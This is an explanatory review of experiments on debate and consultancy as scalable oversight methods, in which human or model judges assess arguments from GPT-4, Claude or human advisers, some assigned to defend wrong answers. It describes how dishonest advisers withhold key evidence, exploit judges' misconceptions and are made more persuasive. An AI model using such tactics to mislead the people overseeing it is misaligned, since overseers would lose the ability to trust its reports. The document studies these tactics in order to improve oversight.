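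A more likely explanation is that these judges hardly needed advisers. Without arguments, they were right 81% of the time, excluding abstentions. They were good readers who had five minutes, the text and excerpts showing them where to look. An argument would help them only if reading it was more useful than spending the same time on the story.

### Debates in which the judge never sees the story

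Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the New York University debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

At the start of a debate, the judge reads the question and states a probability for each option. The two debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's, and after that the judge and the debaters take turns. A speech can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlights quotations so the judge knows they are word for word, but anything else a debater writes may be false. The judge can ask questions, demand evidence and say which points still need an answer. After each round,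 the judge updates the probabilities, which the debaters can see, and decides whether to continue. Both speeches in a round appear at the same time, because debaters with the wrong answer often take longer to write and the delay would give them away.

A consultant's limits are twice a debater's, so that a round of consultancy contains as much text as a round of debate. The consultant defends a randomly chosen answer. Michael and colleagues call an adviser who defends the wrong answer dishonest.

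The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the reference answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, so the judge has to decide whether another round would raise the average score by more than 0.05. Suppose a judge is 80% sure after the opening statements. Stopping there gives an 80% chance of scoring −0.32 and a 20% chance of scoring −2.32, for an average of −0.72. Suppose another round would leave the judge 95% sure two times out of three and down to 50% the third time. The average would rise to −0.52, or −0.57 after the deduction, so the judge should continue. A judge who is already 95% sure averages −0.29 by stopping. Since no score can be higher than zero, another round could raise that average by at most 0.29, and would often raise it by less than the 0.05 deduction.

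Each debater's score is the logarithm of the final probability the judge assigns to that debater's answer, with no deduction for length. A losing debater therefore has no reason to hurry, and a winning debater has to expect that the next round may expose a lie.

### What the judges achieved

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions, including some in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4 did the arguing. The judges were always people.

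| Who argued | Sessions | Judge right | Average rounds | Calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 on both sides (debate) | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 alone (consultancy) | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 | −1.16 |

The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). With this many sessions, the true difference could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 20 points.

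The accuracy ceiling on these questions was about 92.5%. Debate closed 80% of the gap between chance and that ceiling, or (84 − 50) / (92.5 − 50), and consultancy closed 56%. Michael and colleagues did not measure an unaided baseline. If it was 60%, as it was for Khan and colleagues' judges, the shares fall to 74% and 43%. Debate's lead over consultancy is no smaller on this measure.

The debaters' quotations also revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant's unsupported claims carry little weight, so consultants rely on quotations. In a debate, a claim gains credibility if an opponent who has read the story fails to refute it.

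The average scores make consultancy look worse than the accuracies do. A judge would score −1 by saying 50% at the start and stopping, which is better than the −1.24 average for judges of human consultancies. The deduction for four rounds is at most 0.2, so without it they would still have averaged about −1. A judge who always said 74% and was right 74% of the time would have averaged −0.83 before the deduction. The actual judges did worse because they were very confident in some of their mistakes.

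Debate judges were better calibrated than consultancy judges, but only when they stated less than 90% confidence. In that range, debate judges tended to be right more often than they claimed, while consultancy judges were overconfident. Above 90%, judges were overconfident in every kind of session. Debate judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. If a hospital or company accepted all such verdicts and sent the rest to a specialist, about one in eight of the accepted verdicts would be wrong.

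### Where wrong answers won

Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. If consultants were assigned right and wrong answers equally often, this false acceptance rate and the overall accuracy imply that judges accepted about 88% of the right answers. Most of the mistakes in consultancy therefore came from believing a dishonest consultant.

Michael and colleagues examined every wrong verdict, 25 in human consultancies and 24 in human debates, and often found more than one cause. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The consultant could quote passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and omit the one that ruled it out, and a judge who had not read the story did not know what to ask for. Khan and colleagues used language models as advisers and also found that hidden evidence was by far the most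 common cause of error in consultancies.

The judges developed some countermeasures. They asked consultants to extend a quotation in both directions or to quote parts of the story that had not come up yet. Some described how the opposite answer might be true and challenged the consultant to disprove it, which made both honest and dishonest consultants search harder for evidence and gave judges more chances to catch lies. Asking directly for evidence against the consultant's own answer was less reliable, since a dishonest consultant could reply that the story contained none. A cooperative manner did not show that a consultant was honest, because dishonest consultants learned to seem helpful when a judge grew suspicious.

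In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing passage, so the remaining errors were of a different kind. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater used the evidence badly, for instance by leaving out an important passage when it was needed. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 29%, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition the judge held. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Another 8% ended just after the judge switched sides, before anyone could respond to the judge's new reasoning.

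Michael and colleagues think many of these mistakes could be fixed, for example by making judges wait one more round. Six debates ended with the wrong answer after one round, and if all six had come out right, accuracy would have been 88%. If instead the 11 debates in which the honest side used its evidence badly had come out right, accuracy would have been about 92%, almost the ceiling. This second gain is less certain, because training that improves honest debaters would probably improve dishonest ones too.

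### GPT-4 as the adviser

When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 debated poorly, so two copies of it gave the judge little more than one did. It used only about a quarter to a third of its quotation allowance, while people used more than 70%. In debates, 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges rated how well it answered its opponent at 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.5 for people.

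In the consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly, so judges could settle the question by catching it in a clumsy lie or getting it to make a good case for the other option. When GPT-4 defended the right answer, judges who found no lie could not tell whether they had missed one, and the model quoted too little of the story to remove the doubt.

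The false acceptance rate depended heavily on the adviser. Judges accepted 13% of the wrong answers from GPT-4 and 40% of those from human consultants. But they also rejected 26% of the right answers from GPT-4, about twice the share they rejected from the consultants.

When the advisers were skilled people instead of GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies. Michael and colleagues see a trend in which better advisers may make debate more useful and consultancy more dangerous, but neither change is statistically significant. Skill was also not the only difference between the advisers, since GPT-4 had been trained to be helpful and honest, which may have made it unusually bad at lying. Khan and colleagues' human judges later reached 88% accuracy with stronger model debaters.

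### Why the third experiment succeeded

Michael and colleagues point to three changes from the earlier experiments. Their judges could not look anything up, the debates had no fixed length, and judges could question the debaters. The study also used practised debaters, while Parrish and colleagues used hired writers.

The judge's inability to read the story probably mattered most. Parrish and colleagues' second experiment had already added rebuttals, experienced writers and enough time to read everything, but it still let the judge search the text, and accuracy did not change. The judge's questions seem less likely to be the main cause because, according to Kenton and colleagues, Khan and colleagues later found that human judges did no better when they could question model debaters. But no experiment has varied these features one at a time with human debaters, so this explanation remains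 a likely guess.

Debate's success also depends on what the researchers compared it with. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus excerpts with excerpts alone, which is a demanding test because the excerpts already came from both sides. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge sees only the quotations that one side has chosen. No judges in their study saw both sides' quotations without the arguments. Debate may have done better largely because it showed judges both sides' quotations, an explanation that fits well with the earlier finding that excerpts help.

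An additional condition could separate these effects. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) tested language models in a condition called double consultancy. Two advisers argue for opposite answers and the judge reads both, but neither adviser sees what the other has written. Any advantage of debate over this arrangement must come from the advisers answering each other. A version with human debaters would show whether refutation adds anything to hearing both sides.

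### Weaknesses of the comparison

Michael and colleagues did not assign sessions to the four conditions at random throughout the study. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy condition only in June, and people joined and left in between. By the time the team held regular meetings to discuss mistakes, the participants were experienced at judging human debates but still learning to judge consultancies. Practice could therefore explain some of debate's ten-point lead.

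After the researchers adjusted for differences between judges, the odds of a correct verdict were still about half as high in human consultancy as in human debate (p = 0.0487). This adjustment does not account for who was arguing or how much practice the judges had. The evidence is also thin. If one correct debate verdict had been wrong, the p-value of the unadjusted comparison would have risen from 0.04 to about 0.06.

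The 19 judges were a small and atypical group. All of them also worked as debaters, so they knew the tactics from experience, and six were researchers on the project. Their accuracy varied widely. The two best judges got all 36 of their human debates right, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Since the average was 84%, the weaker half must have done considerably worse, and a newcomer without months of practice and feedback might do worse still.

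The judges were also unlikely to have an opinion about the answer beforehand, since they hadn't read the story, whereas people often have firm beliefs about vaccines or taxes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed claims about COVID-19, and the accuracy of those with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when a consultant argued against their initial position. Debate still did better than consultancy in that study.

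Finally, the right quotation often settles a dispute about a story. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, lead researcher Michael (2024) named the use of a single domain as a caveat. Earlier human debates at OpenAI, mostly about counterintuitive physics problems, had run into a difficulty that Michael and colleagues did not see and that no quotation could resolve. A dishonest debater could build a long argument out of many small steps. Both debaters knew the argument was wrong, but neither could confidently point to the faulty step, and the judge could not tell it from a sound argument of the same length.

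### Advisers who choose their own side

Real advisers usually defend the answer they think best and are seldom wrong half the time, so the even split may make debate look more useful than it is. The rates from the human consultancies give an idea of how much this matters. If judges went on accepting 88% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, their accuracy would change with the consultant's as follows:

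| Consultant right | Accepting every answer | Judging the consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 74% | 84% |
| 75% | 75% | 81% | 84% |
| 90% | 90% | 85% | 84% |
| 95% | 95% | 87% | 84% |

Debate's lead shrinks to three points when the consultant is right 75% of the time and disappears at about 86%. At that rate, accepting every answer the consultant gives is as accurate as either method. The table is somewhat unfair to debate because debate judges do not learn which answer a mostly reliable adviser would have chosen. With that information, they might score higher than 84%.

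*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposes a stronger alternative to compare with debate. The adviser picks a side, argues for it, and is rewarded in training for how convincing the judge finds the argument. After training, the adviser's pick becomes the final answer. Suppose that on some question the best case for the right answer would convince the judge 80% of the time and the best case for the wrong answer 60% of the time. If the adviser's side is assigned at random, the judge is right 80% of the time when the adviser argues for the right answer and 40% when it argues for the wrong one, an average of 60%. An adviser that chooses its own side, can predict the judge's reactions and wants to convince will always pick the right answer on this question, but it will always pick the wrong answer on questions where that is the more convincing one.

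Experiments so far have mostly let advisers choose a side without this training. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, along with a chatbot they knew was usually right. The chatbot answered 75% of the questions correctly. After consulting it, people were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answers. Half of the participants first read arguments for both options. This group was not significantly more accurate overall than the other half, but it was more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong.

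Experiments with language models as judges show a similar pattern. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments where only the advisers had the text, a single adviser chose the right answer 88% of the time, and it convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a second model criticise a first model's solutions to programming and logic problems. In three of five model pairings, this lowered the judge's false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points compared with hearing only the first model. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and its criticism did not help.

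*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) questions whether the judge's accuracy is the right measure, because a judge who accepts everything a mostly truthful model writes will be highly accurate without supervising it. The paper proposes measuring how much more an adviser gains by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. A rough version of this measure is the difference between the win rates of honest and dishonest advisers. In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, honest consultants won about 88% of the time and dishonest ones 40%, a difference of 48 points. In the human debates, the figures were 84% and 16%, a difference of 68 points. The even split between honest and dishonest advisers cannot by itself explain debate's advantage here, because these win rates do not depend directly on how often advisers are dishonest. The rates could still change if judges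 came to trust an adviser who is usually right. They are also averages, so lying may remain the better strategy on some questions in either format.

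## Language models arguing about a text the judge cannot read

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 argued so poorly that debate helped judges no more than consultancy did. Khan and colleagues tried again with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and with methods for making its arguments more convincing. Their experiment is the largest of this design with human judges, with 953 judgements in the final test. Judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, 78% after hearing from a single consultant, and 60% with no help.

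### How the experiment worked

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a company that supplies annotators, and paid them $35 an hour. The recruits practised for a week on easy questions about magazine articles, seeing the reference answer after each one. Then, without feedback, they judged 24 hard questions about science fiction stories. The researchers kept 21 of the judges, dropping those who disagreed most with the others or explained their verdicts badly. They did not select on accuracy, because a method for supervising answers that nobody can check should not depend on an answer key. Ranking the judges by accuracy afterwards gave much the same order. The results therefore describe people who are good at this task, and an unselected group would probably score lower.

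The final test used 47 questions from QuALITY. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposing answers over three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. A lone consultant had up to 300 words per round, so both formats gave the judge at most 900 words. The judge either read a finished transcript or could comment and ask questions between rounds. No judge saw the same question twice, and the researchers rotated the questions among the formats. This avoids a weakness of Michael and colleagues' study, in which judges had more practice with debate than with consultancy.

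Debate's lead over consultancy is clear for finished transcripts (p = 0.001) but only just significant for sessions in which the judge took part (p = 0.048). The 953 judgements cover only 47 questions, about 20 judgements each, so they are better evidence about these judges than about whether the result would hold for new questions. But debate also beat consultancy in every pilot that included both, and the pilots used different questions.

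### How much of the gap debate closed

The share of the gap that debate closed depends heavily on the expert ceiling, which Khan and colleagues did not measure:

| | Accuracy | Share closed if the expert ceiling is 89% | Share closed if it is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 62% | 45% |
| Debate | 88% | 97% | 70% |

A debate is almost as good as reading the story if the ceiling is the 89% that Pang and colleagues' readers achieved on QuALITY's hard questions, but nearly a third of the gap remains if the ceiling is 100%.

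A separate analysis suggests that 89% is too low an estimate of how accurately informed readers can answer. Several people had judged each question in each format, so Khan and colleagues combined their verdicts, giving more weight to confident judges. With up to six verdicts per question, accuracy in debates rose to between 95% and 98%. A group of people who have not read a story is unlikely to know more about it than its readers do, so informed readers should be able to reach at least 95% on these questions. A single debate judge closed 80% of the gap if the ceiling is 95%, and 74% if it is 98%. These figures are more believable than 97%, although one reader working alone might be less accurate than a group.

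For any given question, each judge had also read a different debate transcript, so combining their verdicts may have cancelled out the judges' mistakes, the honest debater's mistakes, or both.

### What happened when judges were unsure

Judges stated how likely each answer was, in steps of five points, up to a maximum of 95%. They could not answer 50%, so their confidence in the answer they chose was always between 55% and 95%. When Khan and colleagues dropped the judgements of finished debates with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the judgements remained, and 94% of those were right. If overall accuracy was 88%, the accuracy of the dropped judgements follows:

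(0.88 − 0.65 × 0.94) / 0.35 = 0.77

Out of 100 debates, the judges would be confident in 65 verdicts, of which about four would be wrong, and unsure about the other 35, of which about eight would be wrong. Using the threshold to set aside the unsure verdicts would therefore remove two thirds of the errors, along with 27 correct verdicts. If someone read the stories and settled all 35 cases correctly, overall accuracy would rise to 96%. If that reader were right only 89% of the time, it would rise to 92%.

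The unsure judges were also underconfident. They were right about 77% of the time, though none had reported more than 70% confidence. Khan and colleagues found the same underconfidence across debates as a whole, and judges of debates had better Brier scores than judges of consultancies. But Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident when they reported the highest levels of confidence.

Training may explain some of this difference. Khan and colleagues first showed their judges a score that rewards honest probabilities, but many judges wrongly concluded that they should always claim maximum confidence. The researchers then removed the score, asked for honest estimates, and had everyone spend an hour or two on a calibration exercise from the forecasting site Metaculus. The 95% limit also kept judges from claiming certainty.

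### Why judges still chose wrong answers

Judges reached the wrong verdict in 22% of the consultancies and 12% of the debates, and the researchers read the transcripts of all 161 mistakes. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In another 14%, the judge went along with a consultant who had offered no plausible evidence.

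When the judge chose the wrong answer after a debate, the honest debater was at fault more often than the judge. It had chosen its quotations badly in 67% of these debates and had failed to answer its opponent properly in 26%. Often it did not use a passage in the story that would have settled the question. The judge had misread the debate or overlooked evidence in 25%. In 26%, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with any quotation. These causes overlap, but their frequencies suggest that better debaters would help more than more attentive judges.

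Letting judges ask questions made no difference to accuracy in debates. The researchers had expected judges to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. One likely reason is that a judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know which passage to ask for.

### Why the quotations had to be genuine

Software compared every quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It highlighted exact matches in green and everything else in yellow. A green quotation could still mislead, because the software checked only that the words appeared in the story, not whether the debater had interpreted them correctly. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey during the pilots, 81% said they based their decisions mostly on quotations.

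Without such a check, a dishonest debater could invent a plot in which the wrong answer is correct. Each debater would then accuse the other of making up the plot, and the judge would have no way to choose between two coherent stories.

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by having GPT-4-Turbo judge three versions of the task, in which the advisers could only argue, only quote, or do both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, in both debate and consultancy, and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the side that was wrong. Parrish and colleagues saw a similar pattern in people, whose accuracy rose when they saw excerpts and fell when they also saw arguments. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their human experiment because quotations alone are an unnatural way to present a case.

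In a more recent experiment, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read one debate each about a detective story they had not seen and to name the culprit. The researchers told the models to stick to the facts of the story, but the judges had no quotation checker. About 52% chose the right suspect, which is close to guessing. In most of the debates, one side used a style designed to exploit a bias in human judgement, but the 72 people who read ordinary debates did no better, at 51%. People who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time.

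The missing quotations are only one possible reason for this result. Liu and colleagues used just four stories, all puzzles. The wrong suspect was always the innocent character whom readers of the full story had most suspected. Among the judges who explained their choice, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another. Some of these judges might have picked the wrong suspect even after reading the story.

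### More persuasive debaters and consultants

Khan and colleagues made GPT-4-Turbo more persuasive without retraining it. The model generated 16 versions of each speech. A preference model, in this case another copy of GPT-4-Turbo without access to the story, estimated how likely a judge would be to side with each version over a stock reply that only asserted the opposite answer. The debater used the version with the highest estimate. The procedure never used the reference answer, so it selected only for persuasiveness.

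One debate concerned how a narrator regards Gorb, an Earthman who poses as an alien to get a job. Two candidate speeches argued that the narrator does not admire Gorb, and both quoted the narrator's scorn. The preference model gave one speech a 99.98% chance of beating the stock reply and the other 95%, so the first would be chosen.

To see how persuasiveness affects accuracy, the researchers ran a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision. They summarised the results with Elo ratings, which chess players use. The ratings of two debaters predict how often one beats the other:

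A's expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

The judges in this tournament were language models. Higher-rated debaters had a larger advantage when they defended the right answer. When two copies of the same debater argued against each other, the judges were more accurate if that debater had a higher rating. By contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

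In a debate, a more persuasive liar also faces a more persuasive opponent, who has read the same story and can expose false claims. A consultant works alone, so no one counters its extra persuasiveness when it is wrong. Judges become less accurate if that persuasiveness wins over more of them for wrong answers than for right ones.

Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers, leaving more room to improve on wrong ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that its GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Even if the judge accepted every right answer, it must have accepted over 80% of the wrong ones, so its accuracy was below 60%.

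It is less clear that debaters help by rebutting each other. Khan and colleagues' model judges did at least as well after one or two rounds as after more, even though neither side has seen the other's case in a one-round debate. Cutting debates from three rounds to one did not significantly change the accuracy of Kenton and colleagues' model judges. The opponent may help mainly by quoting what a lone consultant would have left out, which fits why people reached wrong verdicts in consultancies.

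There is less evidence that persuasiveness helps human judges. In one extra experiment, people made 519 judgements on 32 questions argued by weaker debaters built on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Their judgements were less accurate than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, where accuracy on finished debates ranged from 86% to 92%. But the first GPT-4 experiment did not select among candidate speeches, and its accuracy was within the same range. For human judges, a better underlying model may matter more than picking the best of 16 speeches, though each experiment used different questions.

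The ratings also predicted human judges' results poorly. Claude 2.1 was rated 79 and GPT-3.5 −60, so a model judge should prefer Claude in about 69% of debates between them, but human judges' results with the two were very similar. Kenton and colleagues, who used model judges on a wider range of tasks, found that stronger debaters raised accuracy only slightly. Choosing the best of four speeches improved their debaters' ratings but did not clearly improve the verdicts.

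### Training models to win debates

Picking the best of several speeches is an easier substitute for training a model to win. The self-play study did train one, again with a model as the judge, by having Llama 3 8B, a small open model, debate copies of itself about QuALITY stories. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from both. Training then favoured whichever speech left the judge more confident in that debater's answer, whether or not the answer was right.

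The judge was about four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before this stage of training. Training consultants in a similar way brought no such gain. The debaters learned to quote almost twice as many words from the story. The consultants quoted less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. Competition seems to have led the debaters to use more evidence, which helps a judge whichever side produces it.

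This study did not reproduce the fall in accuracy that Khan and colleagues found with more persuasive consultants. Its judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts from earlier experiments, partly to stop it agreeing with consultants too readily. Khan and colleagues may therefore have found the fall partly because their judge agreed with consultants unusually readily. Khan and colleagues' human judges were right in 78% of consultancies, compared with 54% for GPT-4-Turbo, so people were at least harder to mislead.

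The same study measured how much rebuttal contributes. Its judge was right 68% of the time after reading one consultant, 75% after reading two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments, and 77% after reading a debate. Having a case for each side therefore accounts for seven of the nine percentage points that debate gained over a single consultant. Rebuttal accounts for no more than the other two, at least with these small debaters and this judge.

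### One dataset and one kind of advantage

The abstract of Khan and colleagues' paper originally said that debate consistently helps people and models answer questions. Critics objected that this claim generalised from a single dataset and from a setting where only the debaters had the text. The published version of that sentence names the dataset, QuALITY. The restriction matters because debate rarely helped when Khan and colleagues gave model judges the same information as the debaters.

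The researchers acknowledge in their discussion that their strong and weak parties differ only in access to information, whereas future models may also reason better than the people judging them. They add that the models they tested had been trained to be helpful and honest, so the results may not hold for a deceptive model.

They also expect useful debates to depend on evidence that the judge can verify. A debate about physics could draw on experimental data, and one about mathematics might need a simulator. For a scientific question, the relevant evidence might be spread across hundreds of papers instead of one short story, and nobody has shown that a few quotations would be enough. A model's answer may also depend on information that it cannot cite, which a checker that matches quotations cannot verify.

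## Debates on science, health and code that test the judge's own knowledge

In many disputes, no hidden text contains the answer. If two advisers disagree about whether anyone has achieved controlled nuclear fusion, the judge has to weigh their arguments against what the judge already knows or believes. Researchers have tested people on such disputes about little-known science, COVID-19 and computer code. Debate raised judges' accuracy by 16 percentage points on the science questions and by 7 on COVID-19. By comparison, Khan and colleagues' debate judges were 28 points more accurate than people without help. The experiments on code were too small to measure a gain.

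### Little-known science

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten for each of ten topics. Each topic has a true general belief and a false one, such as that people have achieved controlled fusion or that they have not, and the specific statements follow from these. In one pair, the true statement is that the Joint European Torus, an experimental reactor in England, produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy, and the false one is that the reactor never generated any plasma.

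Participants first said which general belief they held, then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy gave three speeches of up to 100 words. Others took part in a consultancy, where they questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements. Everyone then chose again. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

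Of the 92 people who read a debate, 38 (41.3%) chose the true statement beforehand and 53 (57.6%) chose it afterwards (p = 0.028). Of the 80 who heard a consultant, 41 (51.25%) chose it beforehand and 39 (48.75%) afterwards.

The p-value compares the debate judges with their own earlier answers, so it does not show that debate is better than consultancy. The final scores don't show this either, because chance alone would produce a nine-point difference between groups of this size about a quarter of the time. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more errors to correct. Even after the debate, its judges were only moderately more accurate than random guessing.

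### COVID-19 claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had firm views. From 650 candidates, the researchers selected as judges 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the advisers, with reference sources to cite, and the judges could question them over three rounds.

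Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies. The ten-point difference between the final scores is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the same 68 people gave all the verdicts, so the evidence is weaker than if 896 different people had each judged once.

### How debate protected right answers

Both experiments recorded each judge's answer before and after the arguments, so the published figures are enough to calculate how often judges gave up a right answer and how often they corrected a wrong one.

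| Questions and format | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Little-known science, debate | 11% | 35% |
| Little-known science, consultancy | 44% | 41% |
| COVID-19, debate | 15% | 45% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 31% | 46% |

Debate corrected no more errors than consultancy did, but judges who started with the right answer mostly kept it. Half the consultants defended a wrong answer, and a judge who started with the right answer and heard one of these consultants had no one defending it, whereas in a debate the opponent would defend it.

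These rates can also be used to adjust for the unequal starting points in the science experiment. If the debate judges had started at 51.25%, like the consultancy judges, and had changed their minds at the rates they actually did, they would have finished at about 63%. Debate's lead over consultancy would then have been 14 points instead of nine. The estimate is rough because it depends on only four people who gave up a right answer after a debate.

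In the COVID-19 consultancies, the false acceptance rate was 63%. Before hearing from a consultant who was wrong, 39% of judges already held the wrong answer. When the consultant was right, the share of judges who chose the right answer rose from 62% to 84%. GPT-4o therefore persuaded about as many judges of wrong answers as of right ones. In the COVID-19 debates, judges accepted the wrong answer 30% of the time. Michael and colleagues' human consultants, who had to work with quotations from a story, got judges to accept 40% of their wrong answers.

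### Judges who start with a false belief

Debate's effect on people who start out wrong matters for supervision, because an adviser could exploit a misconception that many judges share. Both experiments split their results by what judges believed about the topic in general:

| Judges' general belief | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| True belief about the science topic | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
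| False belief about the science topic | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| Mainstream view of COVID-19 | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical view of COVID-19 | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

On the science topics, people with a false general belief gained 24 points from debate, and people with a true one gained nine. The first group gained more because it started with more wrong answers. Debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers in each group (13 of 36 and 6 of 18), so a false belief did not make them noticeably harder to correct. After the debate, people with a false belief were still wrong more often than right. Both groups were small, and Carro and colleagues found no statistically significant change within either.

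The COVID-19 judges' general views had much less to do with their answers. Mainstream judges started only a few points ahead of sceptics, probably because an overall attitude to the pandemic is little help in judging a narrow claim. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone who believes masks work might wrongly reject it because it sounds like an attack on masks.

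Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy and raised the sceptics', so debate's lead over consultancy was 15 points for mainstream judges but only five for sceptics, which could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Mainstream judges accepted 71% of consultants' wrong answers, while sceptics accepted 53%. Sceptics accepted right answers almost as often as mainstream judges did (82% compared with 86%), so general distrust of advisers doesn't explain this gap well. The difference in debate's advantage between the two groups may also be due to chance, since a test of whether that advantage depended on prior belief gave p = 0.13.

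### Whether a debate changes more than one answer

A judge may change one answer but keep the misconception behind it. To test for this, Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. These judges were right 50.6% of the time on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the second question after it.

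The final score is close to the 57.6% scored by judges who answered the question under debate, as expected if the lesson had carried over. But the rise is not statistically significant, and part of it could be because the second question was easier. The difference between the two groups of judges is also uncertain by about 15 points in either direction, so the transfer could be much weaker than it looks.

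The rules of these debates probably made transfer easier, too. Each debater had to argue from the general belief behind its statement, so the dishonest side had to deny that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner as well as misreport American policy. In the opening speeches of one debate, the honest side pointed out that Concorde entered service in 1976, while the dishonest side argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who remembers Concorde can reject that argument at once. If a dishonest adviser could choose its own case, it could admit that Concorde flew and lie only about the policy, which would be much harder for the same judge to catch.

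### Combining several judges

Carro and colleagues also looked at whether groups do better than individuals. After collecting the verdicts, they formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and counted each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards (p = 0.028). When they gave more weight to confident votes, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The two methods differed by only two groups out of 72 after the debate, so there is little reason to prefer either method.

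Voting improved the score by 19 points, but the accuracy of the individual people in these groups rose by only 13. The extra comes from the arithmetic of majorities. If each of three judges is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with this probability:

majority accuracy = 3p² − 2p³

The formula predicts that when individual judges are right 46% of the time, a majority is right 44% of the time, and when individuals are right 59% of the time, a majority is right 63% of the time. A gain of 13 points for individuals becomes a gain of 19 for majorities, which closely matches the experiment. When individual accuracy is below 50%, a majority is less accurate than a single judge, and adding more judges lowers its accuracy further.

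Majority voting cannot correct a mistake that most members of a group share, as can happen when a misconception is widespread. After the debate, majorities were right 83% of the time where most members held the true general belief. Where most held the false one, majorities were right 42% of the time, up from 19%.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one condition, groups of two to four people talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, while a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. In another condition, each person deliberated with two language models that argued for opposite statements, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People in both conditions became about five points more confident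 during the discussion.

### How far to trust a confident judge

When Carro and colleagues pooled the people who had judged the debated question, 61.3% of the verdicts were right. The 28% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, so the rest were right about 56% of the time. In Khan and colleagues' study, where judges worked with quotations from a hidden text, 94% of the more confident verdicts were right.

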